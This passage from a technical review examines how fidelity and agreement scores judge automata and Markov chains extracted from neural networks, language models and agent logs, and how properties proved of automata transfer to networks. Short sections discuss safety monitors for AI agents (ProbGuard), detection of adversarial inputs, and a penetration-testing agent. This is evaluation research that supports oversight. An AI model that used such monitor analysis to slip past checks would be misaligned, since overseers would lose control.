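| Weighted L*, tolerance 0.1 | 1 state | 62.4% | 0 |
| Table of the last three symbols | 8,421 entries | 66.3% | 0.10 |
| Spectral extraction | 12 states | 68.1% | 0.15 |
| Weighted L*, tolerance 0.05 | 152 states | 90.7% | 0.75 |

The one-state automaton predicts the same distribution after every string, so 62% agreement with this network requires no memory. The automaton also passed the sampled check because its probabilities were all within 0.1 of the network's at every point sampled, yet its top symbol differed from the network's at 38% of positions. With 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 is twice the average probability of a symbol.

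Another of their networks comes close to the second invented case. Its language depends on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are even or odd. A table of the last five symbols cannot keep track of this. It disagreed with the network's top symbol at 18.9% of positions, but its ranking score over the top two symbols was 0.991. If each disagreement swapped the network's two most likely symbols, the second was on average about four-fifths as likely as the first at those positions, so the network probably gave the two symbols similar probabilities in most of these disagreements.

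Weighted L* recovered the correct structure, with 4 to 9 states, for that language and two others that no table of recent symbols of any length can capture, and it agreed with the network on every top symbol. It did much worse on English verbs spelled letter by letter, where an automaton with 4,999 states reached 69.9% agreement and a table of the last five letters reached 90.1%. Weiss and colleagues did not report perplexity, because spectral extraction does not always return probabilities. They compared top symbols and rankings, so their results do not show how close the probabilities were.

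### Better labels with worse probabilities

In the studies above, the two kinds of score often come from different models or different strings. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison on natural language in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks sorted news titles into seven topics and Wikipedia comments into toxic and non-toxic, so the probabilities are over classes, not next words. The researchers clustered the networks' output distributions into 40 states for the news task and 20 for the comments, and counted the moves between states for each word.

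One modification made the automaton keep part of its weight in its current state after each word, to retain more of the earlier context. Wei and colleagues measured how often the automaton's labels agreed with the network's, and the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between their predicted distributions, which is the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Unlike Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds 0.69 nats. It is about 0.19 nats for the first invented case.

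| Task | Automaton | Label agreement | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | without the change | 80% | 0.10 |
| News topics | with the change | 82% | 0.13 |
| Toxic comments | without the change | 91% | 0.02 |
| Toxic comments | with the change | 92% | 0.03 |

On both tasks, the automaton's labels matched the network's more often, but its probabilities were further from the network's. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the automaton partly staying in its current state, which makes its distribution shift less with each word. The differences are small and the paper gives no range over repeated runs, but the direction is the same on both tasks.

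All these figures compare the automaton with the network, not with the correct labels. The news network was only 81% accurate on the data, so an automaton with 82% agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 99% accurate. Wei and colleagues once treat agreement as accuracy, describing a baseline that agreed with the network on 26% of titles as classifying a quarter of the titles correctly. Given the network's errors, the baseline's accuracy could have been anywhere from 7% to 45%.

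### Cutting a probability at a threshold

Many yes-or-no networks compute a number for each string and accept the string if the number passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Agreement at one threshold provides little information about agreement at another. Suppose a network gives three strings the values 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, and the extracted model gives them 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, both accept all three strings, so fidelity is 100%. At 0.9, they disagree on the first and third.

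Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, avoided the threshold by comparing the network's output directly with the automaton's. Their version of L* learns a regression from the network's hidden vectors to the automaton's state weights, and uses it to choose which strings to test next as possible counterexamples. A string is a counterexample if the two outputs differ by at least 0.05.

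Okudono and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. With one setting, the mean squared error against the network, on strings not used to train the network, averaged 0.00044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. A plain search through strings in order of length did slightly better, at 0.00042, when given a similar amount of time. Okudono and colleagues consider such errors small because the outputs range from 0 to 1, but this also depends on how much the outputs vary within that range. If a network's outputs varied by only 0.02 from string to string, predicting the same value for every string would do equally well.

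Another of their networks learned to output 0 for unbalanced parentheses and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ for balanced ones nested to depth N, which is 0.5 for (), 0.75 for (()) and 0.875 for ((())). Accepting every string with an output of at least 0.5 separates balanced from unbalanced strings but discards the depth. An extracted model that gave every balanced string with parentheses the value 0.5 and every other string 0 would therefore have perfect label agreement with the ideal function but contain no information about nesting depth.

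A threshold on the probability of a whole string is even less useful. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1/c strings can reach a threshold c. At c = 0.001, any language model accepts at most 1,000 strings and rejects the rest. Two unrelated models would therefore agree on almost every long string.

Label agreement is still the right score when only the label has consequences, as with a filter that blocks every message that scores above a fixed threshold. Felicio gives the example of *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger model checks them. If the larger model always outputs its most likely token, it accepts a draft token exactly when the two models' top tokens match, so it would accept every draft token in the first invented case and none in the second. If the larger model samples instead, it accepts a draft token with probability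 1 minus the total variation, which is 52% in the first case and 98% in the second.

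## What do agreement scores show about abstractions of large language models?

Large language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) much as recurrent language models predict the next symbol, so the same agreement scores apply to them in principle. But most are transformers, which can use every earlier token, so the information they work from grows with the text instead of being held in a hidden state of fixed size. Anyone who extracts an automaton from a transformer must therefore first decide what counts as a state.

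The alphabet is also far larger. A ten-state automaton over 0 and 1 has 20 transitions for L* to work out, while one over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 500,000. Researchers therefore often restrict the model to a few tokens or replace its output with a handful of labels, such as "search" or "edit file". If people or another language model assign these labels, the agreement score also depends on the labelling.

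### When a model disagrees with itself

The recurrent networks discussed so far always give the same output for the same string. A language model usually samples its output from the probabilities it predicts, so it may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Its *self-agreement* is the share of prompts on which two independent runs give the same answer. Without this figure, readers cannot tell whether an extracted model's disagreements with the language model are errors or result from the language model's randomness.

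Suppose that a language model sorts messages into "safe" and "unsafe" with a self-agreement of 90%. An extracted automaton gives each message a fixed label, and a tester compares these labels with a single run of the model. The automaton's best possible score depends on how the model's randomness is spread across messages. In case A, the model gives every message its usual label with probability 94.7%, so two runs agree with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 90%. In case B, the model always gives the same label to 80% of messages and picks either label with equal probability for the rest, so two runs agree on 80% + 10%, or 90%, of messages.

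| Compared with one run of the model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the model | 90% | 90% |
| Automaton that gives the model's usual label | 94.7% | 90% |
| Automaton that samples from the model's exact probabilities | 90% | 90% |

With two labels and 90% self-agreement, the highest expected score for a fixed-label automaton lies between 90% and 94.7%. A fidelity of 92% could therefore mean that the automaton still makes avoidable errors (case A) or that it has reached its limit and scored slightly higher by chance (case B). A fidelity of 99% on a large sample would suggest that someone had fitted the automaton to the same recorded answers, or had measured self-agreement on different prompts.

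In case A, an exact copy of the model's probabilities scores lower than an automaton that discards them. A fairer test would run the model many times on each prompt and compare the frequencies of its answers with the automaton's probabilities. One can also make the model always choose its most likely token, but the score then applies only to that setting.

Randomness lowers agreement more over many steps. If two runs agree with probability 90% at each step, they match for ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time, and once they differ, each continues from a different history. It therefore makes sense to give the automaton the recorded history and score only its prediction of the next step.

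Self-agreement can also apply to success and failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) studies the reliability of *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, usually with tools such as a search engine. It proves that when repeated runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task, the probability that all of them succeed is at least as high as it would be for independent runs. For two runs, let R be the success rate and P the probability that both succeed. Then:

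self-agreement on success = 1 − 2R + 2P

An agent's average success rate (R) does not show whether it succeeds on the same tasks each time. If R is 72% and the runs are independent, two runs both succeed on 52% of tasks (P) and have the same outcome, success or failure, on 60% (self-agreement). If R is still 72% but P is 67%, self-agreement is 90%.

### Learning automata by querying transformers

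Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples requires a state space as well as labels. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) adapts the search to transformers. It treats the activations that the final layer converts into output probabilities as the state. (A Moore machine is like a DFA, except that its states can output any symbol.)

Unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, these activations do not determine the outputs for later symbols, because the transformer computes them from the whole string each time. For grammar 4, a transformer should accept both 0 and 00, and its final activations only need to encode that answer. They could be identical for the two strings, yet when one more 0 is added to each, the transformer could still accept 00 and reject 000. Kolen's objection that similar hidden states may lead to different later outputs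 therefore applies even to identical states when these activations are used as the state.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) treats a transformer as a machine that moves between continuous states as it reads each symbol, then uses L* to extract a DFA from that machine. It describes these state changes as more of a "simulation" than a true picture of how transformers process formal languages. Label agreement between the DFA and the transformer would still be meaningful, but next-state agreement would compare the DFA with the simulation. Methods that need only labels, such as Mayr and Yovine's, don't depend on these simulated states.

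Other learners extract probabilistic automata, as Weiss and colleagues did from recurrent networks. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extended the theory behind minimal DFAs to language models. The method uses a chosen rule for when two next-symbol distributions are equivalent, for example when they have the same most likely symbol. Two strings then belong to the same state only if their distributions are equivalent after every possible continuation.

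If the chosen equivalence produces finitely many states, the language model is *regular* in this sense, and the algorithm can recover the automaton. A given large model may not be regular. The result also depends on which equivalence is chosen, since an automaton that is exact for "same most likely symbol" may not match the model's probabilities.

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) extends this approach to models with constrained output, where a rule sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero. It defines an equivalence that handles these zeros, learns an automaton without zero-probability transitions, and applies the method to GPT-2, an early large language model. Constraining the output makes the alphabet manageable and lets researchers focus on a particular question, such as whether a model has a gender bias.

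But a constraint narrows what the agreement score covers. Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.03 of being "he", 0.01 of being "she" and 0.96 of being something else. If the constraint allows only these two words, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. An automaton with these values has perfect fidelity to the constrained model, but it contains no information about the 96% of cases in which the unconstrained model would have produced another token.

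Agreement scores for the same text can also depend on whether the automaton reads words or tokens, the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into. The same word can often be spelled with different token sequences, such as "unsafe" or "un" followed by "safe", and the model may assign them different probabilities. An automaton over words has to add these probabilities, while an automaton over tokens treats the sequences as separate strings.

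### Markov chains from activations and reasoning steps

One can also record the model's activity, rather than query it, and fit a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current one.

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adapts the clustering methods used for recurrent networks to large language models. The 32 layers of the language model Llama-7B output a total of 131,072 numbers for each token. Song and colleagues reduced these to a few dimensions, keeping the directions in which the data varied most, and divided the resulting space into boxes or clusters, each of which is a state. The probability of moving from state A to state B is the share of recorded moves out of A that went to B.

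The study used 12 quality measures, including how far the chain reduced the number of states and how many states in the test data were new. None measures label or next-state agreement. The closest is perplexity, which depends on how well the chain fits the recorded moves. The main test was whether the chain could help detect abnormal outputs, such as false answers. For adversarial attacks, which alter an input to mislead the model, the detector's *AUC* reached 83%. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

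An abstraction can be used to detect false answers even if its transitions are wrong. Song and colleagues gave each state a truthfulness value and averaged the values of the states that an answer passed through. With a Markov chain, this calculation does not use the transition probabilities, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the detector's performance.

More recent studies build similar chains from the reasoning that many language models write out before their final answer. In *PRISM* (2026), another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, sorts each reasoning step into one of four categories: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, or final answer. *PRISM* then estimates the transition probabilities by counting which category follows which. These probabilities can also depend on the last m categories, which gives 4ᵐ contexts, or 64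 for m = 3.

The labelling model's mistakes affect any agreement score for such a chain. Suppose the true categories follow a completely predictable order and each label is independently correct 90% of the time. Both labels in a pair of neighbouring steps are then correct only 81% of the time, so a perfect model of the reasoning would appear to get nearly a fifth of the moves wrong.

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups reasoning steps with k-means. For each step, it computes a matrix from the model's token embeddings, adds it to the total for the earlier steps, and describes the step by the largest eigenvalues of the new total. Because of how these matrices are built, the eigenvalues can never fall as steps are added. Unless the method corrects for length, the clusters will partly reflect how far the reasoning has progressed. A Markov chain over the clusters could then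 predict many transitions correctly just because early clusters come before late ones.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) sets a more direct prediction problem, in which the abstraction is tested against the model's own future activations. It records the activations at the end of each sentence and assumes that the model is always in one of K states, which persist over time and determine how the activations change. Because persistent states are easy to predict, a next-state score would have to be compared with the baseline of always predicting "no change". If a state lasts ten sentences on average, that baseline is right about 90% of the time.

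An abstraction can be evaluated on held-out data without testing next-state agreement. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) clusters a model's internal representations on training data and evaluates the resulting state machine only on new examples. For its interpretability score, one language model describes the course of the reasoning from the full response, and another describes it from the sequence of states alone. The score reflects how well the states preserve the course of the reasoning, which is useful to a reader, but it does not test whether the machine predicts the next state. The paper treats the score as a coarse supplement to inspecting the sequences directly.

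### Automata from agent logs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, extracted automata from the logs of agents that fix software, browse the web or serve customers. Fixed rules turn each message in a log into an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. The automaton's state is the last activity. The automaton has a transition between two activities if one followed the other in the training logs, but the method drops most transitions that occurred only once. The automata for twelve data sets had between 7 and 43 states.

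On held-out logs, the *replay fitness*, which is the share of steps for which the automaton has a transition, was at least 0.997. This measures coverage, so an automaton that allowed every activity after every other would score 1. Next-state agreement would add no information, because the state is defined as the last activity, so any transition that exists leads to the right state.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the automata reject sequences the agents did not produce. On eight data sets, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. Long sequences are easy to reject because a single transition missing from the automaton is enough. Even an automaton that allowed 90% of all transitions would reject 99.5% of random sequences with 50 steps. In a harder test with small changes, the automata rejected 77–100% of sequences in which one activity was replaced,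 inserted or swapped with its neighbour, and 61–98% of those with one activity missing.

Predicting the next activity is more informative. The table shows results for SWE-agent, a software agent with 24 activities. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per step, in bits, and the last column converts it into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the predictor assigned to the activity that came next.

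| Predictor | Cross-entropy | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| All activities equally likely | 4.59 bits | 4% |
| Overall frequency of each activity | 2.85 bits | 14% |
| Automaton (last activity only) | 1.07 bits | 48% |
| Learned predictor with the automaton's state and a longer memory | 0.69 bits | 62% |

The automaton captures much of the agent's behaviour, but the last activity leaves out information that helps predict the next one. The improvement from a longer memory also shows that the agent's randomness cannot account for all of the automaton's errors.

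Cho and colleagues also report that the top prediction matched the recorded next activity between 45.6% and 100% of the time on eight data sets. The recorded activity, which they call ground truth, is what happened in the agent's own run, so the score measures fidelity rather than correctness. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, made the predictions with the automaton's probabilities in its prompt. On one set of customer-service tasks, presenting the same automaton in a different format raised the score from 52.2% to 65.1%, so these scores do not measure the automaton alone. On telecom support tasks, the score was 61.8% without a language model and 45.6% with GPT-4.1-mini.

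It is hard to judge whether 61.8% is high because the main results do not report how often the agent agrees with itself. The logs also contain messages from users and tools, which may be easier to predict than the agent's choices. If half of all activities were tool replies that always followed a tool call, an automaton could score 65% while predicting only 30% of the agent's decisions.

A single automaton built from the logs of four language models had a fitness of 1.000 for each model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its behaviour more than the language model does. But an automaton built from all four sets of logs contains nearly every transition any of the models used, so the result was almost guaranteed. Building the automaton from three models' logs and testing it on the fourth's would be more convincing. The better evidence is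 that automata built separately for each model shared 80–92% of their transitions.

### Scoring an abstraction by its usefulness

Other work on agents judges an abstraction mainly by how useful it is. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain full control of a machine. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 vulnerable machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the machine's replies into categories, and the Alergia learning algorithm built a Markov chain by merging states with similar futures.

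In one chain, the agent succeeded immediately 30% of the time after discovering a certain weakness. If each of the 20 runs reached that point once, that is six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the chains by using them to advise a weaker model, which succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help. The best form of advice raised this to 17, while describing the most common path lowered it to 1. These results concern a different model from the one the chains describe, so they don't establish how accurately the chains represent the original agent.

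Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) used Markov chains in *ProbGuard* to warn of unsafe behaviour. Experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state in the chain. The probabilities come from counting moves between states in 30 runs per task, with one extra count for every move the experts consider possible. The monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

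Stopping the agent at a strict threshold reduced unsafe behaviour on household tasks from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. Stopping every run at the start would prevent all unsafe behaviour without any model of the agent, so the lower rate alone does not show that the chain is accurate. Warning the agent instead of stopping it gave a better balance, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% completion.

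The same problem arises in tests on a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold that produced it, the monitor raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also derive a PAC guarantee for their chains, but on household tasks it would require between 530 and 100,000 runs. They note that the guarantee would cover errors from limited sampling but not errors from badly chosen states.

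A trivial baseline can also score well. Cho and colleagues built a monitor that detected failing SWE-agent runs with an *F1 score* of 0.904, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures detected. Since 84.3% of the runs failed, raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares its chains with held-out runs. To build a chain, it clusters the steps by features such as tool type, counts the moves between clusters, and adds final states for success and failure. For each of seven simulated agents, it built a chain from 200 runs and predicted what share of another 200 would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. With 200 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so errors of this size could be due to chance.

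However, the simulated runs came from a true Markov chain, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. Another simulation shows that checking agreement on success can miss errors in the chain. In 15 sets of runs, the next step depended on the previous two steps, so a chain that uses only the current state was wrong. A test that compared the times at which runs succeeded did not reject the chain for any set, while a test of whether the earlier step mattered rejected it for all 15.

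*Surrogate Fidelity* recommends validating a substitute model at the level of analysis at which it will be used. A detector needs a test of detection with a sensible baseline. But reading a chain's arrows as a description of an agent's behavior requires knowing how well they predict the next step in new runs.

### Comparing a model with a known automaton

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual comparison. It starts with a known automaton and tests whether a model trained on the automaton's strings has learned it. Because the automaton is the ground truth, the results measure the model's accuracy, not how faithfully an extracted automaton copies the model.

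In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as sequences of directions. The true automaton was the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the transformers' output, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The transformers' route planning also broke down when detours were introduced.

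Grammar 4 shows how valid predictions can coexist with a wrong automaton. Suppose that a model always gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4. Its most likely next symbol is always 1, which is valid because it can never complete the forbidden 000. Yet the model keeps no memory of how many 0s it has just read.

The difference appears in longer continuations. The string 00 is valid from the state Clear but not from One, where it completes 000. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest strings that are valid from one state but not from another the *boundary* between them. *Recall* is the share of these strings that the model also accepts from the first state but not from the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's boundary strings that actually separate the two states. The memoryless model accepts 00 after any string, so its recall for Clear and One is 0.

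These measures test whether the model separates strings that lead to different states (*distinction*) and whether it treats strings that lead to the same state alike (*compression*). The memoryless model treats all strings alike, so it has perfect compression but fails completely at distinction. A partition with a single region gets perfect next-state agreement for the same reason.

Vafa and colleagues give a larger example based on Connect-4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. In their version, play continues until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. They also show two positions that have the same valid next moves. A sequence of only four moves can distinguish these positions, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not. As with balanced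 parentheses, random testing would rarely find the difference.

The scores depend on what counts as accepting a string, since language models give almost every token some probability. Vafa and colleagues set a minimum probability and treat any token below it as rejected. If the minimum is 0.01 and a model gives an invalid turn a probability of 0.005 at every step, that turn counts as rejected. But a model that samples its output will still make at least one such turn in 39% of 100-step routes.

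The reconstructed street map is an extracted model, and its fidelity to the transformer depends on how it was reconstructed. The distinction and compression scores avoid this problem because they compare the transformer's continuations directly with the true map.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same two ideas to a transformer's neurons. Its transformers wrote out intermediate steps and were almost perfectly accurate on tasks that require tracking a state. For two prompts that lead to the same state, compression is the number of neurons active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. For two prompts that lead to different states, distinction is 1 minus the same ratio. If each prompt activates 100 neurons and they share 80, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67.

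These scores describe the transformer's internal process and can be low even when its behaviour is correct. A transformer could use several groups of neurons for the same state, as recurrent networks seem to use several clusters of hidden vectors. Its compression would then be low even if all its answers were correct. Two prompts for different states could also activate almost the same neurons but at different strengths, which would make distinction low although the transformer could still tell the states apart.

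## What does a property proved of the automaton say about the network?

People often extract an automaton so that they can prove properties of it, hoping that the same properties hold for the network. An automaton has finitely many states, so a computer can check a property for every string, however long. Nobody can run a network on infinitely many strings, and it usually has far too many hidden states to search.

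The standard technique, *model checking*, runs the automaton alongside a second one that tracks the property. For example, we can check that the four-state DFA for "no three 0s in a row" never accepts a string that contains 0000. A five-state machine tracks this property by counting consecutive 0s and staying in its fifth state once it has counted four. When both machines read the same string, they can reach only eight of the twenty possible pairs of states. Checking these eight pairs is enough to prove the property for every string, because in the only pair where the second machine has found 0000, the DFA is in Dead and rejects.

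The imperfect network from the earlier examples agrees with this DFA on most short strings. But its state no longer records the 000 after two more 1s, so it accepts 000011 and violates the property.

### How far can the violation rate shift?

Consider properties of the labelled string, such as "if the string contains 0000, the label is 'reject'". Let v(M) and v(N) be the probabilities that the automaton and the network violate the property on a string from the test distribution, and let ε be an upper limit on the probability that they disagree. Wherever they give the same label, either both violate the property or neither does. A violation by only one of them requires a disagreement, so:

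|v(N) − v(M)| ≤ ε

If ε comes from a sample, this inequality holds at the same confidence level as ε. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) proves the case that matters most in practice, that if the automaton never violates the property, the network violates it with probability at most ε. The inequality covers all such properties at once, including those chosen after the test, because the set of disagreements does not depend on the property.

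The bound is tight enough for common events but not for rare ones. With a fidelity of 99.9%, ε is 0.1%. If the automaton violates a property on 30% of strings, the network violates it on 29.9% to 30.1%. If the automaton's rate is 0.01%, the network's can be anywhere from 0 to 0.11%, or up to eleven times the automaton's rate. Lowering the upper limit to 0.02% would take about 30,000 sampled strings without a disagreement.

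The bound also applies only to the test distribution. In da Silva and Yovine's method, for example, ε refers to trees drawn uniformly at random, which may not resemble the inputs users submit. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the bound in use becomes cε. With c = 50, a disagreement rate of 0.1% could rise to 5%.

For rare violations, testing the network directly gives a tighter bound from the same data. Suppose the automaton provably never violates the property. On 1,000 strings, it disagrees with the network ten times, but none of the network's answers violates the property. At 95% confidence, the ten disagreements limit the network's violation rate to about 1.7%, while the absence of observed violations limits it to 0.3%.

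The automaton is more useful when violations are common. For a simple distribution of strings, one can calculate the automaton's violation rate exactly by tracking the probability of each state from symbol to symbol. If that rate is 30% and the network agrees with the automaton on all 1,000 strings, the network's rate is within 0.3 percentage points of 30%. Counting the network's violations on the same strings would give a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

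### Why "never" does not carry over

If the automaton never violates a property, the network's violation rate v(N) is at most the disagreement rate ε, but not necessarily zero. The network and the automaton could disagree on only one of the more than a million binary strings of length 20, and the network could violate the property on that string. Strings longer than any in the test distribution do not affect ε.

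If the automaton accepts every string that the network accepts, a proof that the automaton never accepts a certain kind of string also holds for the network. Perfect fidelity is sufficient for this but not necessary, because the automaton may also accept strings that the network rejects. These extra strings may cause false alarms, but any string that violates the property in the network also violates it in the automaton.

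A violation found in the automaton is easier to check, because the model checker returns a specific string that can be run through the network. If the network gives the same label, it also violates the property, however low the automaton's fidelity. If the network gives the other label, the violation is a false alarm, and L* can use the string as a counterexample to correct the automaton. The network may still violate the property on other strings.

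Mayr and colleagues describe a case in which every violation that model checking found in an extracted automaton was a false alarm. They trained a network on sequences of actions in a cruise controller, where a "brake" was allowed only after a "gas" or "acc" action, with no other brake in between. The network was 99.91% accurate on 16,000 test sequences. Seven extractions finished within the time limit, and five of the resulting automata violated the requirement. But the network rejected every violating sequence that the model checker returned. They then generated 2 million sequences for each of the five automata and found no violation that both the automaton and the network accepted.

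Running the network on a string shows its output, but one still needs a specification to know whether that output is wrong. Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA as a substitute when the correct grammar is unknown. A disagreement would then show only that the network and the DFA differ, and the DFA could be the one in error.

### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check the property while L* is still learning:

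1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker looks for a string that the automaton accepts but the specification forbids.
3. If it finds one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the program reports a violation. Otherwise, the string goes to L* as a counterexample and the process starts again.
4. If the model checker finds none, the program samples strings and looks for one that the network accepts but the automaton rejects. Any such string goes to L*. If there is none, the program reports that the network satisfies the property.

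A "satisfied" verdict means that the network accepts a forbidden string with probability below ε, at the chosen confidence level. By step 4, the automaton accepts no forbidden strings, so any forbidden string the network accepts would count as a disagreement. The test ignores strings that the automaton accepts and the network rejects. The final automaton can therefore have low fidelity without weakening the verdict.

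Khmelnitsky and colleagues set the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 18,400 strings for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. Since step 4 allows no disagreements, about 300 would be enough for a single test. The extra strings make a lucky pass extremely unlikely, even over many rounds.

Randomly testing the network against the specification gives the same guarantee, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this as a baseline. But the automaton helps find violations and shows what they have in common. If a forbidden string's path through the automaton contains a loop, repeating the loop produces longer strings to test on the network. If those are errors too, they suggest a flaw in what the network learned rather than an isolated mistake. An earlier version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), compared the method on 138 specifications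 with random sampling and with extracting an automaton before checking it. The method found faulty loops for 81 of 109 counterexamples.

### Learning only the violations

Mayr, Visca and Yovine's *on-the-fly checking* uses L* to learn the set of violations, without building a model of the network. A violation is a string that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network and a test of the property on the string and combines the two answers. The property can be any computable yes-or-no test, including another network, and does not have to be regular.

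If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after it has queried a real violation. The automaton then approximately describes the network's errors, though some of the strings it accepts may not be real violations. If the automaton accepts no strings and passes Angluin's sampling test, the network's violation rate is at most ε at the chosen confidence level.

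When L* meets no violations, it immediately proposes the automaton that rejects every sequence, so the method amounts to random testing. It took about half a second on average to check the cruise controller and found no violations in roughly 67,000 sampled sequences, so the violation rate is at most 0.01% with 99% confidence.

Random testing can easily miss errors that are rarer than ε, and the guarantee permits this. Mayr and colleagues checked a network that was trained on strings with two kinds of brackets and was wrong on 0.35% of its test strings. With ε = 0.5%, the longest of five runs took 122.4 seconds and the average was 24.5 seconds, a fifth of that, so the other four runs must have ended almost at once without finding a violation.

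#### Violations that the test data missed

On-the-fly checking also found errors that ordinary test data had not revealed. One network classified logs from Hadoop, a distributed file system, as normal or abnormal. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. Mayr and colleagues checked the property that the network should not accept logs containing message types absent from the normal training logs. They found violations in every run, the first after 1.3 or 5.6 seconds on average, depending on the settings.

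The cause may be the threshold rather than what the network learned about messages. The classifier classifies a log as normal if its total probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a log of ten messages needs an average probability of about 0.21 per message to pass, while a log of two needs only about 0.00045. The learned automaton does include violations in which the forbidden message is one of the first two.

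In another test, the network had to recognise a TATA-box, a stretch of DNA rich in the bases T and A that marks where copying of a gene begins. Every attempt to extract an automaton from this network timed out, but the property check, with ε = 0.0001, finished in about 14 minutes and found no violations in 106,000 random sequences. Roughly two thirds of such sequences lack the required stretch, so the network correctly rejected about 70,000 of them. A network that rejected everything would also have passed the check, and random sequences may not resemble real promoters.

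The approach can be slower than extraction. Mayr and colleagues deliberately trained a network for an online shop on sequences that broke two rules. They found violations of the first rule within four seconds on average. For the second rule, which forbids two purchases in a row, finding the first violation took 37 to 81 seconds on average. Extracting an automaton from the whole network took 8 to 36 seconds.

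The table compares these methods with an ordinary fidelity test.

| Method | If it finds no violation | If it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity test, then a proof about the automaton | network's violation rate is at most the rate of all disagreements | may be a false alarm until someone runs the network on it |
| Property-directed verification | violation rate is at most the rate at which the network accepts strings that the automaton rejects | real, because the program has already run the network on it |
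| On-the-fly checking | violation rate is at most ε, from testing the network directly | real for the strings queried, but possibly false for others that the automaton accepts |

### Robustness on sequences of numbers

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequences of numbers, such as daily prices. Its automata have registers, which store earlier values for comparison with later ones. The property is robustness, which means that no sequence within a chosen distance of a given one gets a different label.

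In each round, the program learns an automaton from the network's labels and compares the two on 600 new sequences. When they agree on a sequence, an exact checker searches for a nearby one that the automaton labels differently, and the program runs the network on it. Of 190 runs on LSTMs and transformers, 142 ended with a confirmed violation, 38 with an accepted automaton, and 10 without a result. The runs that reached a result discarded 1,837 false alarms.

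Acceptance provides less assurance than a confirmed violation. In a single round with these settings, it gives 90% confidence that, on at least 89.5% of sequences, the automaton both agrees with the network and is itself robust. As Hong and colleagues point out, the network may still change its label on a nearby sequence where the automaton does not. Each run also allowed up to ten rounds, and correcting for this lowers the guaranteed confidence below 50%. They propose fixing this with stricter tests, which would take about 460 more sequences per round. The measured agreement is more reassuring, with a median of 99.6% for the accepted automata.

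A confirmed violation does not necessarily mean that the network made a mistake. One of the distances, dynamic time warping, lets a value repeat without adding to the distance, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 are at distance 0. Only the first is strictly increasing, so a perfect classifier of strictly increasing sequences must label them differently. All 38 runs with this distance found violations, 26 of them at distance 0.

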